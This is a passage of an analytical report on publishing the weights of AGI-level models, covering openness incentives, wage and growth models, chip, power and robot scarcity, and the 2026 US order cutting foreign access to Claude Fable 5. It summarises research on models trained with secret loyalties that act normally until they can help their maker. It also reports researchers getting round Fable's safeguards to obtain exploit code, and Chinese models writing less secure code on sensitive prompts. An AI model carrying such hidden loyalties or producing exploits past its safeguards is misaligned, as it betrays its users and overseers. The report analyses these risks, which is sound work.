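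Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, use data from Hugging Face to study why developers publish models. They model developers as choosing how open to be, and other companies as then choosing which AI model to build on. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so a rational developer must expect to gain later. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of rationality, because a developer that misjudged its prospects would look the same in the data as one with a sound long-term plan until its investors stopped funding it.

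Governments are the other obvious source of money. The House committees recommend an American open-weight programme that would give developers public computing, lawful access to closed American models for training, and federal agencies as guaranteed customers. They also suggest prize competitions like those run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A government can pay for a model that nobody can sell at a profit, as it does for basic research. For a large state, $5 billion is not much, and Congress approved the same sum to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in American telephone networks.

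A government that paid for an AGI-level model might well decide that it was too valuable or too dangerous to publish. The proposed programme also relies on closed models to help train the open ones, so if competition from free models stopped private companies from building better closed models, the government would have to pay for those too.

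## Scarcity of chips, energy and robots

If the weights of an AGI-level model were free, competing hosts with enough chips could sell an hour of professional work for a dollar or two. If chips were scarce, customers would bid against one another for them, and the chips' owners would collect much of what a closed developer would have earned. Chips are a complementary input, meaning something a producer needs alongside the model, as are electricity, robots, building sites and manual labour. When one input becomes free, income tends to shift to the owners of those that are still scarce.

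### How far costs can fall

A product might cost $100 to make, with $70 going to cognitive work such as design, planning and accounts, and $30 to physical work. If the cognitive work became free and the physical work still cost the same, the product would cost $30, and no improvement in the model could lower that further. The share of the cost going to suppliers of physical work would rise from 30 to 100 per cent.

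The estimate of a 70 per cent fall in cost assumes that each unit of the product needs a fixed amount of physical work. With unlimited free planning, a builder might waste less material and need fewer hours on site, so the cost could fall further. It would fall by less if builders everywhere expanded at once and drove up the price of physical work.

Economists describe these possibilities with a production function. If *C* is the amount of cognitive work, *P* the amount of everything else and *Y* the output, a common form is

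*Y* = [*aC*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*P*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The number *a* sets how much cognitive work matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace one input with the other. When σ is zero, they must use the inputs in fixed proportions, as in the $100 example. As long as σ is below one, both inputs are essential. Output is then limited even with unlimited cognitive work, and the share of income paid for cognitive work shrinks towards zero as cognitive work becomes abundant. If σ is one or more, unlimited cognitive work gives unlimited output.

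When cognitive work is a share *s* of a product's cost, making it free multiplies the cost by (1 − *s*)^(1/(1 − σ)). For a whole economy in which the supply of everything else stays the same, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

They apply this to a case in which AI does an unlimited amount of the kinds of cognitive work that now account for a third of American GDP. The table also shows what happens to the people who supply the other two-thirds, including manual workers and the owners of machines and land.

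| σ | Fall in cost of the $100 product | Rise in GDP if a third of it becomes free | Rise in income of those who supply the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 82% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 99% | 238% | 406% |

In the top row, output does not rise, but the suppliers of the other inputs gain 50 per cent, entirely at the expense of people who used to sell cognitive work. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, GDP rises by about a fifth (they round it to 18 per cent). These figures assume a sudden change. Over time, displaced accountants would retrain as electricians, which would raise output further and hold down electricians' pay.

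Computers are a partial precedent. They have spread to almost every workplace, but *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that information technology's share of American income has stayed in the low single digits since the 1980s because prices fell so fast. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The table shows that much depends on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy with AGI-level models.

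### Wages when machines can do most tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) breaks human work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises over time. In the model, automation at first raises wages, because it puts plentiful machines to use and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Later it lowers wages, because too many workers compete for too few tasks.

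Labour stops being scarce once machines can do more than *K*/(*K* + *L*) of all tasks, where *K* is the amount of work the machines could do and *L* the amount the workers could do. If *K* is ten times *L*, the threshold is 91 per cent of tasks. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this case, with σ at 0.2, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent. Building machines faster postpones the drop. In a scenario where machines can do every task within 20 years, wages collapse before machines reach that point, and output growth settles at 18 per cent a year.

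Korinek and Suh also consider a sudden advance that makes many tasks automatable when there is hardly any computing capacity to perform them. Publishing AGI-level weights would create a similar situation. At first, each unit of computing earns as much as the worker it replaces. As owners add more computing, wages fall. Once the last workers have left the newly automated tasks, wages start to recover and the return on computing falls sharply, until a chip earns no more than any other investment. The very high returns are therefore temporary, but Korinek and Suh warn that the adjustment may take a long time.

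The baseline model has a single representative household that owns all the capital and does all the work. It therefore shows how income is divided between wages and capital but not among people, which depends on who owns the machines.

*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), ties wages to computing. It separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, which doesn't have to. With AGI and ever more computing, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Output then grows at the same rate as computing. A worker can't earn more than it would cost to rent the computing that could replace them, so if that costs $5 an hour, a $30 wage has to fall to $5 or less.

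Labour's share of income can't exceed people's share of the economy's total "computing", where each person counts as the machine capacity needed to do their work. When machines can do nine times as much as people, workers get at most a tenth of income. How soon that happens is very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. By those estimates, the computers are equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 people. But the figure for the world's computers dates from 2023, and by the estimates given earlier, a million modern chips could run 3.8 million copies of Kimi K3. Models evidently need much less computing than the brain figures suggest, although K3 can't do everything a person can.

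Wages in Restrepo's model don't fall to zero, and in total they are at least as high as before AGI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so an efficient economy must pay them at least that much. He acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the machines for another limited resource, such as land. Restrepo serves on an advisory council of Anthropic, which would gain or lose depending on how governments respond to such predictions.

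How abruptly automation affects workers depends on whether chips or algorithms limit it. When chips are scarce, firms automate a task only once they have computing power to spare, so workers move out of it gradually. If chips are plentiful and algorithms are the limit, each advance can suddenly cut some workers' pay. A public release gives everyone the algorithm at the same time, so by this reasoning a chip shortage would protect some workers and enrich chip owners while it lasted.

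Jones and Tonetti think large effects will take longer, because the tasks that machines can't do, which they call weak links, hold back everything else. If machines did 95 per cent of tasks without limit and people did the rest, output would be about 3.6 times as high at σ = 0.3, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people improve at the last 5 per cent. In that case the share of income going to capital, including compute, falls towards zero, because machines are abundant and people who can do the remaining work are scarce. If machines can eventually do everything, the capital share rises to 100 per cent. In an intermediate case it stays near its present level of roughly 40 per cent.

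Jones illustrates the difference for workers with radiologists and Uber drivers. Radiologists do more than read scans, and they have become more numerous and better paid since 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training them. Uber drivers are at greater risk because a self-driving car does their whole job.

The speed of change in Jones and Tonetti's model depends on which historical pattern they project forward. If AI continues the pattern of American business in general, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its earlier trend. If every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040. The paper is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms had automated in each decade. Halving those estimates cuts the measured gap between machines' and workers' annual productivity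 growth in American business from at least 3.6 percentage points to at least 0.1.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because they think firms will automate work much sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. How much bottlenecks matter depends partly on how quickly people could expand the supply of each scarce input.

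### Chips and memory

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to the Epoch AI estimate cited above. At that pace it grows tenfold in two and a half years. As estimated earlier, a million B300s running Kimi K3 could do the work of almost 16 million people. Matching the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would take about ten million B300s. If an AGI-level model needed similar hardware, chips would probably be scarce for several years after its release, and longer if people found new uses for cheap cognitive work.

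A large increase above the trend would require new chip factories, which take years to build and equip and depend on a few suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial source of the machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips, and Jones gives those machines as an example of a weak link. Korinek and Suh expect chips and chip factories to be bottlenecks in the short term, but point out that people can build more of both. The supply of some of the minerals they require is harder to expand.

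Memory could run short even where processors do not, because a model like K3 needs so much of it. Public weights could make this worse by letting companies run private copies. If a thousand companies each run a copy on eight B300s but need only five agents at a time, they tie up 8,000 chips to run 5,000 agents. A shared host that fits 30 agents on each eight-chip server would need about 1,300 chips. Companies that insist on privacy would leave much of their memory idle, and their demand would raise the price for everyone else.

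### Electricity, land and permits

Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, but running many chips takes a lot of it. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a million chips would need 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 15 cents per chip per hour, compared with about $4.40 to rent the chip at the small customer's price used earlier.

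If power is short, the owner of an idle chip would pay far more than ten cents a kilowatt-hour to run it. At that rent for the chip, the owner would gain by running it at any power price below about $2.90 a kilowatt-hour, so a power company with spare capacity in the right place could charge many times its normal rate. This extra income is a scarcity rent, which people earn by owning something whose supply cannot quickly grow. It would shrink as data-centre owners installed their own gas turbines, solar panels and batteries, or built in places with spare power.

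Sites with planning permission, a strong grid connection and enough cooling are scarce, even though most large countries have plenty of land. A government can issue more permits by changing its rules, so this shortage is partly a political choice. AGI-level models could speed up the engineering studies and the paperwork, but residents could still object to power lines near their homes.

In Korinek and Suh's model, a resource whose supply can't grow has a lasting effect on wages. They assume that a fixed factor such as minerals earns 10 per cent of all income and that machines take over tasks at a slow, historically normal rate. Wages would rise forever without the fixed factor, but with it they peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. The owners of the fixed factor do well because their income grows in step with output. Restrepo is more optimistic about such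 limits because he expects AGI to help people expand the supply of land and energy.

### Robots and the industrial explosion

An AGI-level model can't do physical work without robots, so that work would stay expensive until there were enough of them. Epoch AI, in *How fast could robot production scale up*, finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types. High-precision reducers, the gears that let a joint move slowly and exactly, would limit faster growth, though most other components would not. The present supply of reducers could support about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly 30 times current output, and Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond.

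Robot output would take nearly 15 years to grow thirtyfold at the average rate, so the ceiling would matter only if demand surged. AGI-level models could easily cause that, since robots today are limited as much by their software as by their hardware. Even then, Epoch AI expects output to stay close to current trends until new factories open.

Davidson and Hadshar argue in *The industrial explosion* that growth could become much faster, in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. They estimate that workers would become about twice as productive, that better management would triple output, and that about twice as many people would do manual work. Together these effects would increase physical output roughly tenfold within a few years, though they are uncertain about the size of each one. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and robots and factories together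 could build a complete copy of themselves about once a year. The third stage relies on nanotechnology, machines that build things at a very small scale.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from data on American industry and concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling every week and the natural resources that would limit such growth.

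Korinek and Suh's model helps show what it would take for the economy to double every year. In their simulations, a machine produces goods worth half its own value each year and loses a tenth of its value to wear. If owners reinvested everything, the economy would grow by 40 per cent a year and double in a little under two years. Because the household in the model also consumes, growth is 18 per cent and doubling takes about four years. Annual doubling would require machines that produce at least three-quarters of their own value each year, even if nobody consumed anything. Present-day machines, as Korinek and Suh describe them, do not produce that much, though better-designed factories might.

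The tenfold increase in the first stage is also hard to reconcile with weak links. In the earlier formula, making a third of GDP free raises output tenfold only if σ is about 0.85, far above Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. The comparison is rough, because Davidson and Hadshar count physical output and assume that many office workers move to manual jobs. But they clearly expect free cognitive work to make physical work much more productive, whereas Jones and Tonetti's calculation holds the physical side fixed. Few factories that hire management consultants triple their output, but most factories have never had a good engineer watching every machine all day.

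Robot makers produce about 17,000 humanoids a year and would need to double output twelve or thirteen times to reach 100 million a year, roughly the number of vehicles the car industry makes. That would take almost 40 years if output doubled every three years and a little over twelve if it doubled every year. Either way, physical labor would stay scarce for years after cognitive labor had become cheap, so people who can do physical work and the owners of the first robots would earn more.

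### Who owns the scarce inputs

A few companies and countries control most of the hardware, and none of them would lose it if someone published a model's weights.

| Input | Main owners or suppliers | What limits quick growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD (United States); Huawei (China) | Factory capacity |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), using ASML's machines (Netherlands) | New factories and printing machines |
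| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | New factories |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta (United States); Alibaba, Tencent (China) | Chips, power, permits |
| Electricity | Local utilities and power producers, many of them state-owned | Plants and grid connections |
| Robots | Manufacturers in China, Japan, Europe and the United States | Precision parts, new factories |
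| Sites and permits | Landowners and governments | Planning rules, local consent |

The United States has the largest share of AI data centres but depends on Taiwan and South Korea for the parts inside them. China has fewer advanced chips, but it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. If everyone had the same model, China's advantages in electricity and robots would matter more. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still achieve industrial dominance. If the weights were public, such a state wouldn't need to have built the best model itself.

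Nvidia, TSMC and the large cloud companies are publicly traded, so many people outside the industry own part of them through pension funds. Still, wealthy households own most shares in most countries, and many people own none.

### Whether public weights would spread the wealth

Publishing the weights of an AGI-level model would end the premium a closed developer could charge for it. Who would gain depends on whether chips are scarce. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a copy of the model does work worth $50 an hour and costs $1.17 an hour to run. That leaves $48.83 an hour for someone to keep.

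| | Enough chips for every worthwhile job | Too few chips |
|---|---|---|
| **One closed developer** | The developer keeps most of it | The developer and the chip owners divide it |
| **Public weights** | Customers keep most of it | The chip owners keep much of it |

With public weights and too few chips, the rent for a chip would rise until the least valuable jobs dropped out. If the least valuable job still running were worth $20 an hour, hosts would charge $20 an hour for every copy. A customer whose job was worth $50 an hour would keep $30. A server running 30 copies would bring in $600 an hour, about 17 times the $35 rent in the earlier estimate. Companies that already owned chips would receive a windfall, and those ordering more would pass much of it on to Nvidia, the memory makers and TSMC.

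Public weights therefore spread wealth widely only when hardware is plentiful. While hardware is scarce, they may transfer a developer's profits to the owners of hardware and energy. In the earlier table of chip owners, the large company had 1,250 times as many chips as the small group, and free weights would not change that ratio. Income could even become more concentrated if cloud companies owned most of the chips and no longer had to share the profits with several developers.

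Some of the gains would still spread. Closed developers could no longer deny a country or a competitor access to AGI, and a hospital with one server could use it for whatever its staff thought most valuable. As more chip factories opened, the extra return on chips would shrink, as in Korinek and Suh's model, and customers would gradually keep more of the gains. The owners of good sites, minerals and cheap power might keep their gains for longer.

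Cheaper services also don't replace a lost salary. If Restrepo is right that most income will eventually go to the owners of computing, people who depend on wages would need a share of that income, however cheap the model became. He suggests either redistributing it through a universal income or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns. Unlike a tax on land rent, which leaves the amount of land unchanged, a heavy tax on chip profits would discourage companies from building the factories that would end the shortage, so a government would have to choose the rate and timing carefully.

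## Loss of one company's or one state's control over the best models

A government can tax the owners of AGI-level models only if it is stronger than they are. A company with the only such model could decide who used it and on what terms, and other states might be unable to resist the demands of a state that had the only one. Publishing the weights would end this exclusive control, but it would also make the model available to governments that the developer would have refused as customers.

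### What sole control is worth

A state with the only AGI-level model could use copies of it to design weapons, analyze intelligence and find flaws in an enemy's software. By the estimate given earlier, a million B300 chips running a model like Kimi K3 could do the work of almost 16 million people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that his main fear is an authoritarian government building better models than America's and using them for "permanent military superiority" or for extreme repression at home.

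The military advantage of having the best model depends on how long the lead lasts. A state can exploit a newly found software flaw the same day, but it needs years to test and build a new missile. If the lead were four to eight months, rivals would have an equal model before most new weapons left the factory. The lead would have to be much longer to matter for missiles as well as cyberattacks.

A sole supplier can also refuse service. A company could cut off a competitor, and its government could order it to cut off a whole country. This does customers little harm while other suppliers' models are nearly as good. But if a country's firms had replaced most of their accountants and programmers with copies of one model, losing access would stop work at many firms at once, as a general strike does.

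### Power without other people's cooperation

People who seize power have always needed other people's cooperation. In August 1991, elite Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader who can use machines to do the work of soldiers and civil servants would not need their cooperation.

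"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could staff the army and ministries with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who trains a model could give it a secret loyalty, so that it worked normally for its users until it had a chance to help its maker. A small group could also have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking.

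Public weights help most against exclusive access, because opposition parties, courts and rival agencies could use the same model to look for signs of a plot and to protect their own networks. They help less against secret loyalties. Outside researchers could examine the model, but they have no method that reliably finds a well-hidden loyalty, and if the published model had one, so would the copy in every organisation that downloaded it.

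Public weights could increase the danger of AI that is loyal to one person. The ruler of a country without an AI industry would otherwise have to rent a model from a foreign developer, who could refuse him or notice what he was doing with it. With the weights, he could fine-tune a copy to obey only him. A thousand eight-chip servers would run about 30,000 copies, enough to read intercepted messages around the clock. This would cost roughly $154 million a year at the large customer's price used earlier. He would still need people to make arrests until he had robots to do it.

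Public weights therefore protect best against whoever controls the leading AI project, but they may help autocrats elsewhere. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend three measures less drastic than publication: sharing developers' strongest models with several independent bodies, training models to refuse to help with coups, and letting auditors look for secret loyalties.

### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

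On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to two of the world's best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them three days earlier, offering Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. A letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The requirement covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

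Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, even though Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. It did so because the requirement took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed online.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior American officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

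Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. Kimi K2.7 belongs to Moonshot's line of open-weight models, so if the tests are right, foreigners could still get this ability from China. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, about 100 cybersecurity leaders sided with Anthropic in a public letter that said the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

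The legal basis was also new. Lutnick relied on a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In an article on Mondaq, Mayer Brown found no precedent for using that rule to require licences for every foreigner everywhere. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as an export. Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

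On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped harmless programming requests more often, and it had promised the government earlier access to future models. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what had settled the Commerce Department's concern about foreign nationals. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request.

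The order worked because every request to Fable passed through servers that Anthropic controlled or could have switched off. If the weights had been public, Lutnick could have forbidden American companies to host the model for foreigners, but a copy in Paris or Bangalore would have kept running. That would have helped foreign hospitals and banks and, if the danger had been real, foreign attackers as well.

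### What other governments concluded

Within days, officials and advisers in several allied countries were treating dependence on American models as a weakness. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the order went a significant way towards normalizing such cut-offs. It also noted that Fable 5 had throttled itself when users seemed to be collecting its answers to train a student model, a technique called distillation. Distillation had almost certainly helped Chinese laboratories catch up, so the throttling closed one way out of dependence.

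In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether reliance on American companies in health, education and security had made Britain vulnerable. According to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not address the security question directly. She said Britain should build strength in technologies "that no one else can do without". This would give Britain bargaining power by making other countries more reluctant to cut it off, without requiring it to make everything itself.

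India had joined Anthropic's cyber defence programme only weeks before the order. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that a senior official said the government would raise access through diplomatic channels. The government was already seeking a much larger budget for Indian models. The German Marshall Fund reports that officials in Brussels were preparing to reduce technological dependence on the United States with the kind of measures that Western analysts had long recommended using against China, and that the order strengthened the officials' view that Washington was unreliable.

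Some people concluded that open weights were the answer. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, urged his government to get organisations to use smaller open-source models, both Indian and Chinese, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026). The Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable went offline and cited the order as evidence that nobody could rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 per cent, The Next Web reports.

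Public weights are attractive to such countries because they remove the largest cost of independence, which is building the model. "Building a Fable-class model is a compute and funding game", the Indian researcher Paras Chopra wrote after the order, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*. Leading laboratories have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and some may have over a million. Running a finished model takes far fewer. A government with a million office staff would need 100,000 copies if one in ten used a copy at any moment. At 30 copies per eight-chip server, that would take about 27,000 B300s and cost about $514 million a year at the large customer's price. Many middle-sized countries could afford this, though few have that many chips now.

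Private companies have been less alarmed than governments. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that most European businesses still put performance ahead of sovereignty, and that the French defence company Thales signed an agreement with Google in May for a "sovereign cloud" in Germany. An 18-day outage of one model in 2026 was only a nuisance because customers could switch to another. A ministry that had replaced a third of its staff with one AGI-level model would have much more reason to keep its own copy.

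### Beijing's support and its caution

American internet companies once gave away email and social networks and made money from users' attention. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, describes Chinese AI companies as continuing this strategy, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private.

The USCC, a US congressional commission on China, offers an industrial explanation in *Two Loops*. It argues that free models let Chinese factories, logistics firms and robot makers adopt AI cheaply. Their use generates real-world data that developers can feed back into the models, and American companies would find that data hard to replicate. This is a better explanation of why Beijing wants its models in every Chinese factory than of why it lets foreigners download them. The State Council's instruction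 to seek "international influence" explains the foreign access more directly.

Publishing weights also helps a developer that is short of chips. Moonshot could not serve all the customers who wanted Kimi K3, but hosts abroad can run it on hardware that Moonshot could not have bought. China's strategy may also be less unified than it looks from Washington. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that a wide range of actors produce China's open models, with different commercial plans whose long-term viability is uncertain.

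The day after K3 went online, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, he warned about how AI was advancing, The Wire China reports.

The Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to Chinese models, and it has several reasons for caution. The People's Liberation Army uses some of the same models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a July tender for one of its cyber training facilities required DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. These models give the army no advantage over an enemy that can download them too. The government also censors its citizens, so it has reason to fear models that they can retrain at home.

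Publishing weights benefits a country that is behind, but a country with the best model would lose its lead by doing so. Beijing therefore has the most reason to stop publishing if a Chinese model reaches AGI level before any American one. If it did stop, countries that had relied on Chinese releases for their independence would have only the last version they had downloaded.

### American dependence on Chinese models

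Members of Congress worry that the United States is becoming dependent on Chinese models. In their November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare them to DJI's drones, which police forces, farmers and power companies bought because they were cheap and good. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, because a company can alter one, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees also found that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model repository over a year. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent comparison, behind six Chinese ones.

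The three companies the committees studied described different degrees of reliance on Chinese models. IANS reports that Airbnb's customised versions of Qwen handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing one, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Cursor built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, which the public learned only after an independent developer worked it out.

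Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Airbnb runs its Chinese models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Airbnb had earlier told CNBC that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to Enterprise DNA.

The chairmen's position softened during the investigation. In April they wrote to Airbnb that firms using these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). In July they told DoorDash that they understood why companies wanted cheaper, more adaptable models and less reliance on a few closed suppliers (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino,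 Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks*, 2026).

A supplier has much less power over companies that download its model's weights than over those that use a hosted model. Washington's order ended the use of Fable in a single evening. Beijing could not have switched off Airbnb's assistant that way, and even in DoorDash's worst case, the old model would still work for six months. Beijing could still withhold the next version, which would hurt more if models were improving quickly, since a company stuck with an old one would fall behind its competitors.

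A separate worry is that models may have hidden behaviour. CNAS argues that widespread use of Chinese models spreads security weaknesses and the Communist Party's ideology "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". According to Bot Mutiny, the House report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This may be an accident of training, but if it were deliberate, it would be a mild form of the secret loyalty that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Keeping the model on an American server would not prevent it.

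### Rivals, sanctioned states and deterrence

The main argument against public weights is that they give the same ability to everyone's enemies. Sanctions make it hard for a state such as Iran or North Korea to buy advanced chips or hire foreign experts, but they can't easily stop it from downloading weights. If such a state smuggled in 8,000 B300s, it could run about 30,000 copies of K3, enough by the earlier estimate to do the work of about 125,000 people. A large state with a million chips could still run 125 times as many copies. But publication would save the smaller state from having to train a comparable model itself. With 1/125 of the leader's computing power, it would otherwise have one about 2.7 years after the leader, according to the formula used earlier.

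To prevent this loss of control, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states much as they restrict nuclear material, by tracking chips, protecting weights and requiring safeguards. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model would defeat weight protection entirely and make the required safeguards largely ineffective.

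Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, could threaten every other state's survival. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to it, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to race ahead. They call this form of deterrence between great powers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

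Published weights fit awkwardly into this scheme. Nobody can sabotage a file that thousands of people have copied, but a rival also has less reason to bomb a data centre, because publication has ended the monopoly. The danger would come from whoever was training the next model. That training takes a great many chips, so the sites would still be few enough to threaten.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND criticize the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme threatens an attack to prevent something a rival has not yet done, which could encourage states to strike early. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments may be unable to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, so they might act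 too late or attack a project that was no threat. Public weights would help a little, because everyone could test the published model and know the minimum capability their rivals have. They would also make hidden projects more dangerous, since each could start from the published model.

Public weights would weaken an agreed slowdown in a similar way. Two states that agreed to stop training larger models might be able to inspect each other's data centres. If the weights of an AGI-level model were public, more states could use copies to speed up their own research, and the agreement would have to include them. Suppose each party has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word in a given year, independently of the others. An agreement between two parties would then have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the year, and one among ten about 60 per cent. This estimate is crude, because one party's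 cheating makes others more likely to cheat, but it shows why negotiators would rather deal with a few developers.

In practice, the United States is concentrating on chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced licence requirements for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also required licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same rule formally repealed an earlier rule that had included controls on model weights but was never enforced.

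Amodei also regards chips as the most effective control. In his July statement for Anthropic, he said his main fear does not depend on whether a Chinese model's weights are public, because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the army and the security services. He opposes banning open weights as a category. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such limits, but the argument does not depend on that interest.

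### How much of a monopoly would remain

Publishing the weights of an AGI-level model would end most of the developer's power to refuse service. Anyone with a suitable server could keep using that version, whatever the developer or its government decided. Customers without one would still need a hosting company, and that company's government could order it to stop serving them.

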